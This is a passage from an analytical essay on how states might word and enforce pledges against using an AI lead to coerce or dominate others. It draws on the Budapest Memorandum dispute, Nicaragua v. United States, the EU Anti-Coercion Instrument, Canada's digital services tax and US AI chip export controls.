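The two governments also disagreed about whether the Memorandum was legally binding. The Belarusian spokesman said it was. His government told the OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki process, that the Memorandum was registered with the UN as an international agreement, but registration does not determine whether a document is a treaty. A statement attributed to the US embassy in Minsk, dated April 2013, said that the Memorandum was not legally binding but that Washington took its political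 commitments seriously. It also denied that the sanctions were meant to gain any advantage for the United States. Kramer had been more careful in 2007, referring to both "political commitments" and "obligations".

The Memorandum provided only for consultation, so no one had the job of deciding who was right. Belarus appealed to Britain and Russia as the other guarantors, but Britain belonged to the European Union, which had its own sanctions against Belarusian leaders. Belarus also demanded action from the OSCE, which works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any finding against itself.

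Bargaining settled more than argument did. From 2008 to 2010, the United States and the EU suspended some sanctions in exchange for human rights improvements that the Congressional Research Service calls very modest. Relations worsened again after a disputed election in December 2010. When the United States imposed more sanctions, the Belarusian Foreign Ministry called them an "egregious violation" of the Memorandum and suspended talks on exchanging the country's highly enriched uranium for a less dangerous kind. The dispute over the promise, which had helped to remove nuclear weapons from Belarus, therefore delayed the removal of material that could be used to make them.

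### A pledge with a court attached

Not all of these disputes can be blamed on the lack of a judge, because the American pledge to Iran in 1981 had one. Under the Algiers Accords, which ended the hostage crisis at the US embassy in Tehran, the United States pledged that it would be its policy "not to intervene, directly or indirectly, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs". The two countries also set up a tribunal in The Hague, with three Iranian, three American and three neutral members, that could make binding decisions on disputes about what the accords meant and whether each side had kept them.

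In August 1996 Iran filed a claim, known as Case A/30, that the United States had broken the pledge by interfering in Iran's internal affairs and imposing economic sanctions. The press had reported that Congress was funding covert action against the Iranian government, and President Clinton had just signed a law penalising foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas.

The wording allows the United States several replies. It could say that it was describing a policy, not accepting an obligation, though "pledges" is an odd verb for that. It could say that declining to trade with Iran, or with companies that invest there, is a decision about America's own affairs. It could also say that it imposed the sanctions in response to Iran's conduct abroad, such as its support for armed groups, which is not an internal affair. This last argument is much weaker as a defense of spending money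 to change Iran's government.

No ruling on the merits appears to have followed in the thirty years since, during which the United States imposed several further rounds of sanctions. The tribunal settled thousands of commercial claims, which suggests that it could do its job when the question was how much one party owed another. Whether a superpower had intervened in its adversary's politics was a different kind of question, and a tribunal with members from both countries had good reason to leave it until last. B would gain little from a court that may take thirty years to rule.

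### How A could defend itself

These disputes suggest how state A might argue about AI. Suppose A has pledged not to use its lead in AI to coerce other states for its own advantage. State B jails a group of journalists. A then orders its companies to stop providing B's ministries with cloud computing and AI models, and says it will lift the order when the journalists are free. B calls this a breach of the pledge.

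A could start by denying that it has coerced anyone. If the pledge does not define coercion, A can say that it only stopped selling something, while B can say that its ministries stopped working. They may agree on every fact and still disagree about what counts as coercion, as Washington and Moscow did about what counted as "advantage".

If the pledge has a purpose clause, A has a better defence, because it can say it acted for the journalists. Drafters like purpose clauses because they narrow a promise to the conduct people object to, and the US–China cyber pledge of 2015 also had one. But a purpose clause makes the breach depend on what A's officials were thinking, which B cannot see, and A can always offer a respectable motive that is at least partly true.

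A could also admit the pressure and say that the pledge was never meant to cover a case like this. The Assembly tried to rule out exceptions in its 1979 resolution, which forbade states to seek dominance "under any circumstance or for any reason whatsoever". The Soviet Union still claimed one, on the grounds that the Afghan government had invited it in. Democratic Kampuchea had in effect made an exception even before the vote. Its delegate spoke approvingly of calls for political, diplomatic and economic pressure to make Viet Nam withdraw, and then voted for a text that rejects "all forms of pressure". He had a point, since it is hard to see how states could enforce a rule against domination without putting pressure on a state that breaks it. States will claim exceptions to a pledge even if it doesn't mention any, and A will be the first to say what they are.

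A might then add that its promise was only political. This doesn't make the conduct any better, but it shifts the argument from what A did to what kind of document it signed. If nobody has the authority to decide, A doesn't need to win any of these points as long as it can keep the argument going while the cut-off is useful. The American embassy's statement about Belarus combined several of these defences in a few lines. They work quite well together because A succeeds unless B can answer all of them.

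### The case for vague words

This history makes vague pledges look worse than they are, partly because disputes leave more of a record than compliance does. If Soviet or American officials ever dropped a plan because of the Basic Principles, there may be little record of it.

Vague words also make agreement possible. In 1979, China and the Soviet Union were enemies with large armies on their shared border, yet both voted for the same text. Neither would have voted for a list of offenses written by the other. If A and B can't yet agree on what domination is, a vague pledge at least lets them publicly oppose it and gives B something to quote later.

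Being able to quote a vague pledge can matter a good deal. The Helsinki Final Act was not legally binding, and its promises on human rights were broad. In 1976, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to report on whether their government was keeping those promises. Western governments raised individual cases at follow-up conferences, and historians often give this pressure some credit for the later opening of the Soviet bloc. Unlike the 1979 resolution, the Act had people who recorded violations and regular meetings to discuss them.

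China's 1979 draft shows how easy it can be to get around precise rules. It mentioned mercenaries, puppet governments and arms exports because states used those to dominate others at the time. A state that controlled its neighbours through their reliance on its AI models could comply with nearly all of it. The adopted text rejects every form of pressure, "political, ideological, economic, military or cultural", so it would already cover such control.

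In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone gives the law its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, when a case comes up. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, both for the people who must guess what they mean and for the courts. So rules make more sense for conduct that happens often, and standards for conduct that is rare or comes in many different forms.

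Suppose that A and B need twenty days of talks to write a precise rule on one kind of conduct. Arguing about an incident takes three days under a vague standard and one day under the rule, so the rule makes up for the time spent writing it after ten incidents. Export licences come up every week, so a rule about them would soon save more time than it took to write. A might use AI to disable B's satellites once in fifty years, or never, so it would make little sense to spend months on a precise rule about it.

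But Kaplow's case for standards relies on courts, whose rulings gradually make a standard clearer by showing how it is likely to apply in later cases. Without someone to interpret it, a vague standard between states stays vague. No court clarified any of the four promises in this section, and after more than five years of argument, Belarus and the United States were no closer to agreeing on what the Memorandum forbids.

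International law also tends to resolve doubts in favour of the state that made the promise, at least when it made the promise alone. In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that codifies international law, adopted guiding principles on unilateral declarations. Under these principles, a public declaration can legally bind a state if the state meant it to, as France's statements on nuclear testing did. But a declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and if its scope is in doubt, it must be interpreted narrowly. If A simply announces that it will not seek a position of dominance in AI, a court might well find that A is not bound. If A is bound, the court would probably choose the narrow conduct reading over the position reading.

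B would do better with the same words in a treaty. Courts read treaties by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and in 2009 the International Court of Justice refused to assume that treaty limits on a state's sovereignty must be read narrowly. Even if A will only make an announcement, B can easily improve its position by replying at once, in public, with a list of the acts it takes A to have ruled out. Under the 2006 principles, other states' reactions count in working out a declaration's legal effects. If A does not dispute the list, it will find it harder to say later that it meant something else.

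## Economic coercion and the line between pressure and breach

Economic coercion would be near the top of B's list and the hardest item to word, because states constantly put economic pressure on one another and regard most of it as normal. Coercion is pressure intended to change a state's decision on a matter it is entitled to decide for itself. To complain of coercion, B has to show that the matter was its own to decide and that A went beyond ordinary bargaining.

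### The legal test

International law prohibits intervention as well as force. The UN General Assembly said in its 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration that no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights and to secure "advantages of any kind" from it. The Budapest Memorandum, which Belarus and the United States quarrelled over, contains the same phrase.

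The International Court of Justice (1986) set out a two-part test for unlawful intervention after Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and arming rebels against its government. A state intervenes unlawfully if it interferes in a matter that another state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses coercion to do so. If state A offers state B a loan to change its tax law, A meets only the first part of the test, because it is trying to influence a free choice without coercing B. If A threatens B to make it withdraw from a neighbour's territory, A meets only the second part, because B was never free to occupy that territory.

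The Court called coercion the essence of unlawful intervention but did not say where coercion begins. It said only that coercion is particularly obvious when a state uses force or supports an armed rebellion, and most of the case concerned such conduct.

Nicaragua also complained about economic measures by the United States, which had ended its aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90% in 1983, and imposed a complete trade embargo in May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these steps were lawful on their own but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The Court replied, with almost no reasoning, that it could not regard them as a breach of the principle of non-intervention.

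Lawyers still disagree about how broadly to read that reply. It may mean that refusing to trade is never coercion in law, or only that these particular measures were not severe enough. The second reading fits the Court's wording, which referred to the action "here complained of". Either way, B would be unwise to rely on the general rule if A stopped selling it AI services, because a total embargo by a superpower that was also arming rebels had not been enough.

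### A treaty of friendship

The same embargo did break a treaty, the 1956 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation between the two countries. Nicaragua argued that a treaty of friendship obliged the United States not to behave in an unfriendly way. In the treaty part of *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice declined to go that far, holding that the treaty's purpose was friendship in the specific fields it covered, "not friendship in a vague general sense".

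In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice said that a state may normally stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless it has promised otherwise. The United States had promised freedom of commerce between its territory and Nicaragua's, so the court found that its sudden and complete embargo was a breach. Cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota was not, because the cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. Nor was ending aid, which had been voluntary.

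A bare non-domination pledge is as general as the word "friendship" in that treaty's title. B also needs something like the treaty's article on commerce, such as a promise that A will not suspend AI services that B's hospitals already use. But a specific promise covers only what it mentions, and even a 90% cut in the sugar quota did not breach the article on commerce.

The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests, and the Court decided for itself that the embargo was not necessary. The main world trade agreement instead allows a government to take security measures that it *considers* necessary, which leaves a court much less to decide. Either side could also withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice. The United States gave notice on the day it announced the embargo. If it had done so a year earlier, the same embargo would have broken no promise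 to Nicaragua. B should therefore want a notice period at least as long as it would take to find other suppliers.

Winning the case helped Nicaragua little. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings before this stage, and it lifted the embargo only in 1990, after Nicaraguan voters had replaced the government.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his 1969 essay "Coercion", distinguished threats from offers by comparing each with a baseline, which here means what state B could expect if state A had made no demand. A threat would leave B worse off than the baseline if B refused, while an offer would leave B better off if B accepted and no worse off if B refused.

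Suppose A tells B that it will supply B with AI models if, and only if, B votes with it at the UN. This is a threat if A has been selling B the models for years, and an offer if A has never sold B anything. In one of Nozick's examples, an addict's usual dealer says he will now supply drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. The addict could have expected to buy as usual, and against that baseline the dealer is making a threat. The same proposal from a stranger would be an offer, but the addict may find it just as hard to refuse. The baseline therefore does not measure how much pressure B is under, and the law would need another test for that.

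"What B could expect" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what B would predict or what B is entitled to. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does him a favour. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the beating the slave would predict, but a threat if the baseline is his entitlement not to be beaten. Nozick thought such cases should be judged by the baseline the slave would prefer.

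In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argues that A coerces B if A proposes to wrong B and B has no acceptable choice but to give in. On that test, a threat to stop selling AI to B is coercion only if B is entitled to keep buying it, and the Nicaragua judgment suggests that without a treaty B usually has no such entitlement. A pledge that specifically promised continued supply would create one, making a later cut-off wrongful.

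A can also move the baseline by making B rely on its AI. Suppose B's national income is 100 when its ministries and companies run on their own old software. A sells them AI cheaply, and after five years B's income is 110. By then the ministries and companies have let staff go and scrapped the old systems, so if A stopped selling, B's income would fall to 92. A now tells B to weaken its privacy law or lose the service. B sees a threat to take away 18. A may argue that 10 of the 18 came from its AI and that it is free to withdraw them. But B would lose the other 8 only because it relied on A, and A could avoid much of that damage by giving B time to rebuild.

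A can shift the baseline without giving B anything. It could impose a 50% tariff on some pretext, wait a year, and then offer to lower it to 15% in return for a concession. If the baseline is the month before the proposal, this counts as an offer rather than a threat. A could also sell AI services one month at a time and call every renewal a favour, so that B could never say it had expected the next one.

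### How dependence becomes power

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, described this method in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade strengthens a country by supplying useful goods and by giving it influence over partners who could not easily replace it as a buyer or seller. In the 1930s, Germany bought crops from south-eastern Europe, often above world prices. By 1938 it took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. The Bulgarians gained from these sales, so the threat of losing them was powerful.

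Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger gave this idea a mathematical form in "A Framework for Geoeconomics". In their model, B can give in and keep its trade with A, or refuse and be cut off. B would lose *L* if it were cut off and *d* if it met the demand, so it gives in as long as *d* is no greater than *L*. The most A can extract with the threat is therefore *L*, which is B's whole gain from dealing with A. A can raise *L* by making several threats at once, for example against B's exports and its supply of AI.

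Suppose B has a national income of 1,000 and A's tariffs would cost B 15. B values its digital tax at 10 and its alliance with a third country at 60. A can use the threat of tariffs to make B repeal the tax, but not to make B end the alliance.

A standard formula from trade economics gives a rough idea of how AI would change this. If A cuts B off, B's real income is multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(*a*/(*e* − 1)), where *s* is A's share of the AI that B buys, *a* is the share of B's total spending that goes on AI, and *e* measures how easily B can replace A's AI with someone else's. The table shows how much of its 1,000 B would lose if *e* is 2, meaning that other suppliers' AI is a fairly poor substitute.

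| A's share of B's AI supply | Loss if AI is 2% of B's spending | Loss if AI is 10% of B's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 67 |
| 90% | 45 | 206 |
| 99% | 88 | 369 |

If AI is 2% of B's spending and A supplies half of it, B would lose 29 if A both imposed tariffs and cut off its AI (15 plus 14, assuming the losses add up). Under that threat, B would repeal the tax but keep its ally. Once AI is 10% of B's spending, B would lose 82, which is more than the 70 it would lose by making both concessions, so A can demand both. The only change is that B uses AI more, since the tariff and A's share of B's AI supply are the same.

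The losses also rise steeply as A approaches a monopoly. When AI is 10% of spending, reducing A's share from 99% to 90% saves B 163, more than further reducing it from 90% to 50% does. In a later paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger similarly argue that countries could protect their economic security quite well by diversifying a few key supplies, without giving up much trade. So B would benefit a great deal if A promised not to stop it from keeping a second supplier, even a small one.

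The numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on *e*, whose value for AI is unknown. If *e* is 4, the loss of 206 falls to 74. Good open models that B could run itself would raise *e*, though perhaps not in the first weeks after a cut-off. The model also leaves out much of politics. B may refuse a demand it could meet because it expects another one next year, and A may hesitate because carrying out the threat would lose it sales and scare its other customers. Their fear gives A a commercial reason to make a pledge, since countries that expect coercion will pay to avoid depending on A.

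*L* limits how much A can extract from B. On the conduct reading, a large *L* is not in itself a breach, so B needs the pledge to define which act would be one.

### The European Union's definition

The EU has one in force. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, economic coercion exists when all of the following are true:

- A country outside the EU applies a measure affecting trade or investment, or threatens to.
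- It does so to prevent, stop, change or obtain a particular act by the EU or a member state.
- It thereby interferes in their legitimate sovereign choices.

The definition is broader than it first appears. A "measure" can be an omission, so failing to renew an export licence could count. A "particular act" includes stating a position, so the EU could complain about pressure on a minister to retract a remark. But the measure must be attributable to a state under international law. If A's biggest AI company dropped a European customer entirely on its own initiative, the regulation would not apply.

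The regulation also has a purpose clause, but it is easier to apply than the one in the Budapest Memorandum. The EU has to show that the other government wanted a particular act, and a government making a threat usually has to say what it wants. The EU does not have to show that the government wanted an advantage for itself.

Motive does enter into the five factors the EU must weigh. It must consider how severe, broad and lasting the measure is, whether the country has a pattern of such interference, and how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty. The other two factors are whether the country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first made a serious, good-faith attempt to settle the matter. The regulation doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two officials could agree on all five and still disagree on whether the EU had suffered coercion.

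The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines a case, normally for no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, to confirm the finding by a qualified majority, normally within another ten weeks. The Commission must then give the other country a chance to negotiate before adopting countermeasures, which must be proportionate to the injury.

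The Council does not appear to have confirmed a case of economic coercion yet. Its clearest opportunity came in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them in the EU, until the United States reached a deal to buy Greenland. Whether to sell territory is clearly a state's own decision. French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, but Trump dropped the threat within days and the Council never had to vote.

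Voting is a large part of the problem. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 policy paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), counts 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. A qualified majority requires at least 15 member states, but even the broadest case directly affected only seven. The victims therefore need votes from governments that were not directly affected and may fear being next. They need those votes first to have the act declared coercion, before anyone has proposed a response. The paper recommends that the Commission make that finding and that member states keep control over countermeasures. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, likewise argue that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the constraint is political.

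Changing who votes would not make the EU impartial, because it would still be judging its own complaint. A government accused of breaking a pledge could dismiss the finding for that reason alone. Separating the finding from the response is still a good idea for a pledge, because B's friends may be willing to say that A broke its word even if they are unwilling to punish A.

### Canada's digital services tax

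Canada's digital services tax was a 3% levy on the revenue that large technology companies earned in the country. It applied to Canadian and foreign companies alike and was retroactive. American companies would have owed about US$2 billion on 30 June 2025, according to *Amazon, Google, Meta, and Uber slapped with $2 billion retroactive tax bill* (Price and Gillies, 2025). Three days before payment was due, President Trump ended all trade talks with Canada because of the tax and said he would announce a new tariff on Canadian goods within a week. "Economically we have such power over Canada," he told reporters. "We'd rather not use it." About 80% of Canada's exports went to the United States.

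Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU's procedure could have taken six months to decide whether the threat was coercion.

The threat fits the EU's definition quite well, because Trump threatened a measure affecting trade and taxation is a central sovereign choice. The evidence of purpose is strong but imperfect. Trump suggested removing the tax could restart the talks, but he also said it didn't matter to him. After Canada gave way, his press secretary said that Prime Minister Mark Carney and Canada had "caved", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *White House says Canada's Mark Carney 'caved' to US* (2025).

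The United States also had grounds for complaint. The tax fell mostly on American companies and partly covered past years, and Washington had earlier asked for dispute settlement talks over it, as The Journal reported. The request for talks counts in its favour under the EU's last factor. But Washington did not wait for a ruling, and it threatened all of Canada's exporters, who had nothing to do with the tax. On balance, this was coercion in the EU's sense. It was probably not unlawful intervention, given what the International Court tolerated in 1986, although a new tariff might have broken the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

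Canada gave in to the tariff threat without calling it coercion. In Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025), the government said it was acting "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement" and did not mention the threat. A government in B's position may prefer to be seen as making a deal, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that A has kept its pledge.

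The two sides had hoped to reach a deal by 21 July 2025 but did not. A year later the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that Canada would get no credit for "doing something bad and then undoing it", according to CP24's *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026). Berkowitz and Brown's *U.S.-Canada trade talks collapse, massive tariffs to take effect* (2026) reported that the talks collapsed in August 2026, days after Trump had said the two sides had a deal. The United States then imposed 50% tariffs on about US$20 billion of goods. That was just over 5% of Canada's exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US-Canada trade talks collapse, triggering 50% Trump tariffs* (2026).

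Much of what Canada wanted from these talks was relief from tariffs that the United States had imposed in 2025. Cutting those tariffs in exchange for concessions was an offer relative to mid-2026, when they were already in place, but relative to 2024 it was the second part of a threat that began when the United States imposed them.

Carney said that the American terms would have restricted Canada's trade arrangements with other countries and weakened its protection of the French language and culture (Xinhua, *Why the latest round of Canada-U.S. trade talks collapsed?*, 2026). He did not publish the terms, and people familiar with the talks put much of the blame on late Canadian demands over heavy trucks. If Carney's account is right, the restriction on trade with other countries is the most serious part. It matters more than the annual revenue lost by dropping a tax because losing other trading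 partners would make Canada more dependent on the United States, which would raise *L* and make the next demand harder to refuse. Even so, Carney has said he will not reverse his decision to drop the tax (Karadeglija, *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments*, 2026).

Trump made the threat general on 26 June 2026, when he said that any country imposing a digital services tax would immediately face a 100% tariff on all its goods, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. The day before, the EU had given final approval to a trade deal capping most US tariffs on its exports at 15%, but Trump said the new tariff would "supersede Trade Deals", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*. A Commission spokesperson promised a swift and firm response to unilateral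 measures against the EU's legitimate policies, according to Xinhua's *欧盟回应特朗普关税威胁* (惠, 2026).

### Would the tariff threat break the pledge?

The United States had made no non-domination pledge, so it could not have broken one. If A had made one and acted the same way, whether it had broken the pledge would depend on how the pledge was tied to AI. Trump's leverage came from the size of the American market. A pledge not to use superior AI to control other states would not obviously cover that kind of leverage, even though B would still end up without its tax.

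A could promise never to use tariffs for coercion, but that pledge would cover its whole trade policy, and a large economy is unlikely to make it. A narrower promise could cover threats that use AI, such as threatening to cut off the models that B's tax office runs on. It could also cover any threat that protects A's lead in AI, such as threatening tariffs to stop B from building its own models or regulating A's. A tariff threat over a tax on film streaming would then be allowed, while the same threat over a tax on A's AI companies might not be. That line is a little arbitrary, but both governments could tell whether a demand crossed it.

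It would be harder to cover tariffs that work only because AI has made A's economy so large. Nobody could say how much of A's market power came from AI, so the two states would argue about it in every case.

Sanctions for aggression are easier to judge. If B has invaded a neighbour and A stops selling it AI until its troops leave, A is putting B under heavy pressure, but over a decision B had no right to make. B will deny that it is an aggressor, so A's case is much stronger if others have also called B one. In March 2022, for example, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine as aggression. A must also keep to the demand that justifies the pressure. If B's troops go home and A keeps the sanctions until B changes its government, A is coercing B over a matter that is B's to decide.

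B can also limit its own freedom by making promises. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that a state's domestic policy is normally its own business, but that a state may bind itself by agreement even on free elections. By the same reasoning, if B has agreed not to tax A's companies more heavily than its own, A can complain when B does. But not every other state has the right to enforce B's promises. The Court added that even if Nicaragua's promise of elections had been legally binding, Nicaragua had made it to the Organization of American States, so the United States had no right to insist on it.

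Ordinary trade bargaining mostly concerns matters that both sides are free to decide. If A offers to lower its tariff on B's cars in return for a lower tariff on A's dairy products, B can refuse and keep the terms it already has.

| A's proposal | Is the matter B's to decide? | Is B worse off than the baseline if it refuses? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower your tariffs and we will lower ours | Yes | No | Ordinary bargaining |
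| Repeal your digital tax or face new tariffs | Yes, unless B has agreed otherwise | Yes | Coercion, but a breach only if the pledge covers tariffs |
| Repeal your digital tax or lose our AI services | Yes, unless B has agreed otherwise | Yes, if B already uses them | Coercion and a breach |
| Withdraw from your neighbour's territory or lose our AI services | No | Yes | Neither |

Some cases are more mixed than the table shows. In November 2026, the US trade representative's office, USTR (2026), found that 14 economies had policies on excess manufacturing capacity that burdened American commerce, and it proposed action against them. The subsidies and loans behind such capacity are domestic policy, so a demand to change them touches on sovereign choices. But they also do damage abroad when the surplus goods are sold there. The office also published its proposals and a report on each economy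 before acting, though American officials were judging an American complaint. The size of any resulting tariffs relative to the harm therefore matters. If they roughly cancel out the advantage that B's factories get from subsidies, B can keep its policy and lose only what it was gaining at A's expense. Tariffs ten times that size would punish B for having the policy.

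## Conditions on access to chips, models and computing power

Conditional access means supplying chips, models or computing power only if the recipient meets stated terms. A state with a large market can put pressure on another state by threatening tariffs, and a state that leads in AI can also do so by refusing an export licence or closing an account. Companies and governments already attach terms to almost all the advanced AI they supply, so a pledge that ruled out all conditions would rule out most of that trade.

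B's grounds for complaint depend on what A does with its supply and on the baseline.

| What A does | Baseline | Would a pledge about A's conduct cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never supplies B | No supply | No, unless A also promised not to hold B back |
| Supplies B on safety or security terms | No supply, or the old terms if B was already a customer | No, if the terms concern how B uses and guards the technology |
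| Supplies B on political terms | The same | Yes, if B could lose something it already uses; otherwise doubtful |
| Withdraws supply after B has come to depend on it | Continued supply | Yes, if A makes a demand; if not, only where A has promised notice |
| Disables what B already has | Continued use of B's own property | Yes, with or without a demand |

### Refusing to sell

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries by how much American AI they could have. The rule exempted 18 allies from its limits, capped chip exports to about 120 countries and banned exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Poland, India and Switzerland were among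 the capped countries.

The text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also set conditions for buyers in allied countries. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the allied group without permission, and they could not rent those companies the computing power to train the most advanced closed models. A separate exception let a single buyer import a small amount each year, equal to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

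The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The announcement ended with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance".

A country that has never bought A's chips loses nothing, relative to the baseline, when A refuses to sell. But Poland had been free to buy them before the rule, so a cap would have made it worse off. New models are a clearer case of something never supplied. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic let a select group, mostly US companies and government agencies, try Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced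 cyber AI model* that European banks, software companies and governments could not use it to test their defences. They lost nothing they previously had, but they may have been in more danger than before if attackers were getting similar tools.

A asks nothing of B in these refusals, so a pledge about conduct would cover them only if A had also promised not to bar sales in order to keep B behind.

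### Protection or monopoly

The best case for controls is that AI can help people do terrible things and nobody can take it back once it is sold. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited American intelligence assessments that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and enable mass surveillance. A buyer's promise to use a chip only for medicine is hard to check, and a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in hours. If that is right, a pledge that required A to sell to everyone would be more dangerous than no pledge. B might agree, since the controls also apply to its neighbours. Most states already accept similar limits on nuclear materials.

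The case against the controls begins with an American law, quoted in the same document, under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. If leadership is itself a security interest, any country that catches up is a threat, and the controls have no natural end. The chips that could train a targeting system could also train a model that reads X-rays, so refusing to supply them holds back B's hospitals along with its army. According to ABC News, Xi Jinping made a version of this complaint in July 2026, when he objected to "overstretching" the idea of national security. A sole supplier that decides which countries may catch up holds the kind of monopoly that many people would expect a non-domination pledge to forbid.

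China would probably want its own security exception. It has used its near-monopolies on critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war with the United States, and by August it was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2026).

One rule can serve both purposes. B can check whether a buyer could meet the rule's terms by handling the technology safely, instead of guessing at officials' motives. A US rule of January 2026 on selling certain chips to China included terms that a buyer could meet this way and one that it could not. The version in the Federal Register required the recipient to screen its customers so that banned parties could not use the chips remotely, which a Chinese company could do. The rule also limited shipments of each product to China to half of what American customers received, and a Chinese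 buyer could not raise that limit by handling the chips safely. The cap has a security use, because it leaves less computing power for China's military. But it works by keeping China's total below America's, which a government would also do to preserve a lead.

The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies getting around existing limits by renting computing power in other countries. That aim is reasonable, since there is little point in forbidding a Chinese company to buy chips if it can use the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold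 equals roughly 760 H100s, which is small for a modern data centre. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

A data centre can comply by choosing and screening its customers, so most of these conditions count as security terms. But for the Chinese companies that already rent there, the conditions may amount to a withdrawal of supply with three months' notice.

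The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale, so an American-owned data centre in Singapore could get chips without a licence while a Singaporean-owned one could not. The United States could argue that it can punish an American company more easily if the chips go missing, and Singapore could object that the exemption gives American companies an advantage in its own market. Both would be right, and Singapore's objection matters more to a small country the longer the rule lasts.

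### Joining the right club

Singapore had some reason to expect better, because in December 2025 it was one of seven countries to found Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI needs. By August 2026 the group's declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They do not say who counts as trusted, or what happens when a member stops being trusted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that the offer had no licensing requirement attached "yet".

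China has a group too. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that it had 38 members a month later.

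Reuters then saw a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both groups. Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives", it said. The draft was undated and did not name China, and the State Department would not comment on it. The obvious target was Kazakhstan, then the only country known to have joined both groups. It still belonged to both in October.

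Kazakhstan has the right to decide which international organisations it joins, so this would be a political term. The United States could argue that it is normal for groups to restrict their members' outside agreements. EU members, for example, cannot sign their own trade deals, because a customs union would not work if they did. Pax Silica has a weaker claim to exclusivity. Its declaration does not bar members from joining other groups, so Washington would be adding a condition after countries had signed. The Chinese group's published aims do not obviously conflict with Pax Silica either, though members that share sensitive information about export controls may not want that information to reach Beijing.

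The letter's condition would be part of an offer to a country that has joined neither group, but a threat to Kazakhstan. How serious a threat depends on what Kazakhstan would lose if it were excluded. Reuters mentioned the loss of membership and its shared investment opportunities, but did not report any threat to stop selling chips. Kazakhstan still has reason to worry about that, because both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips and an American licensing delay held up the first, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. It is also planning a data centre complex with 100,000 Nvidia AI chips. A government in that position may give in even if nobody explicitly threatens its chip licences.

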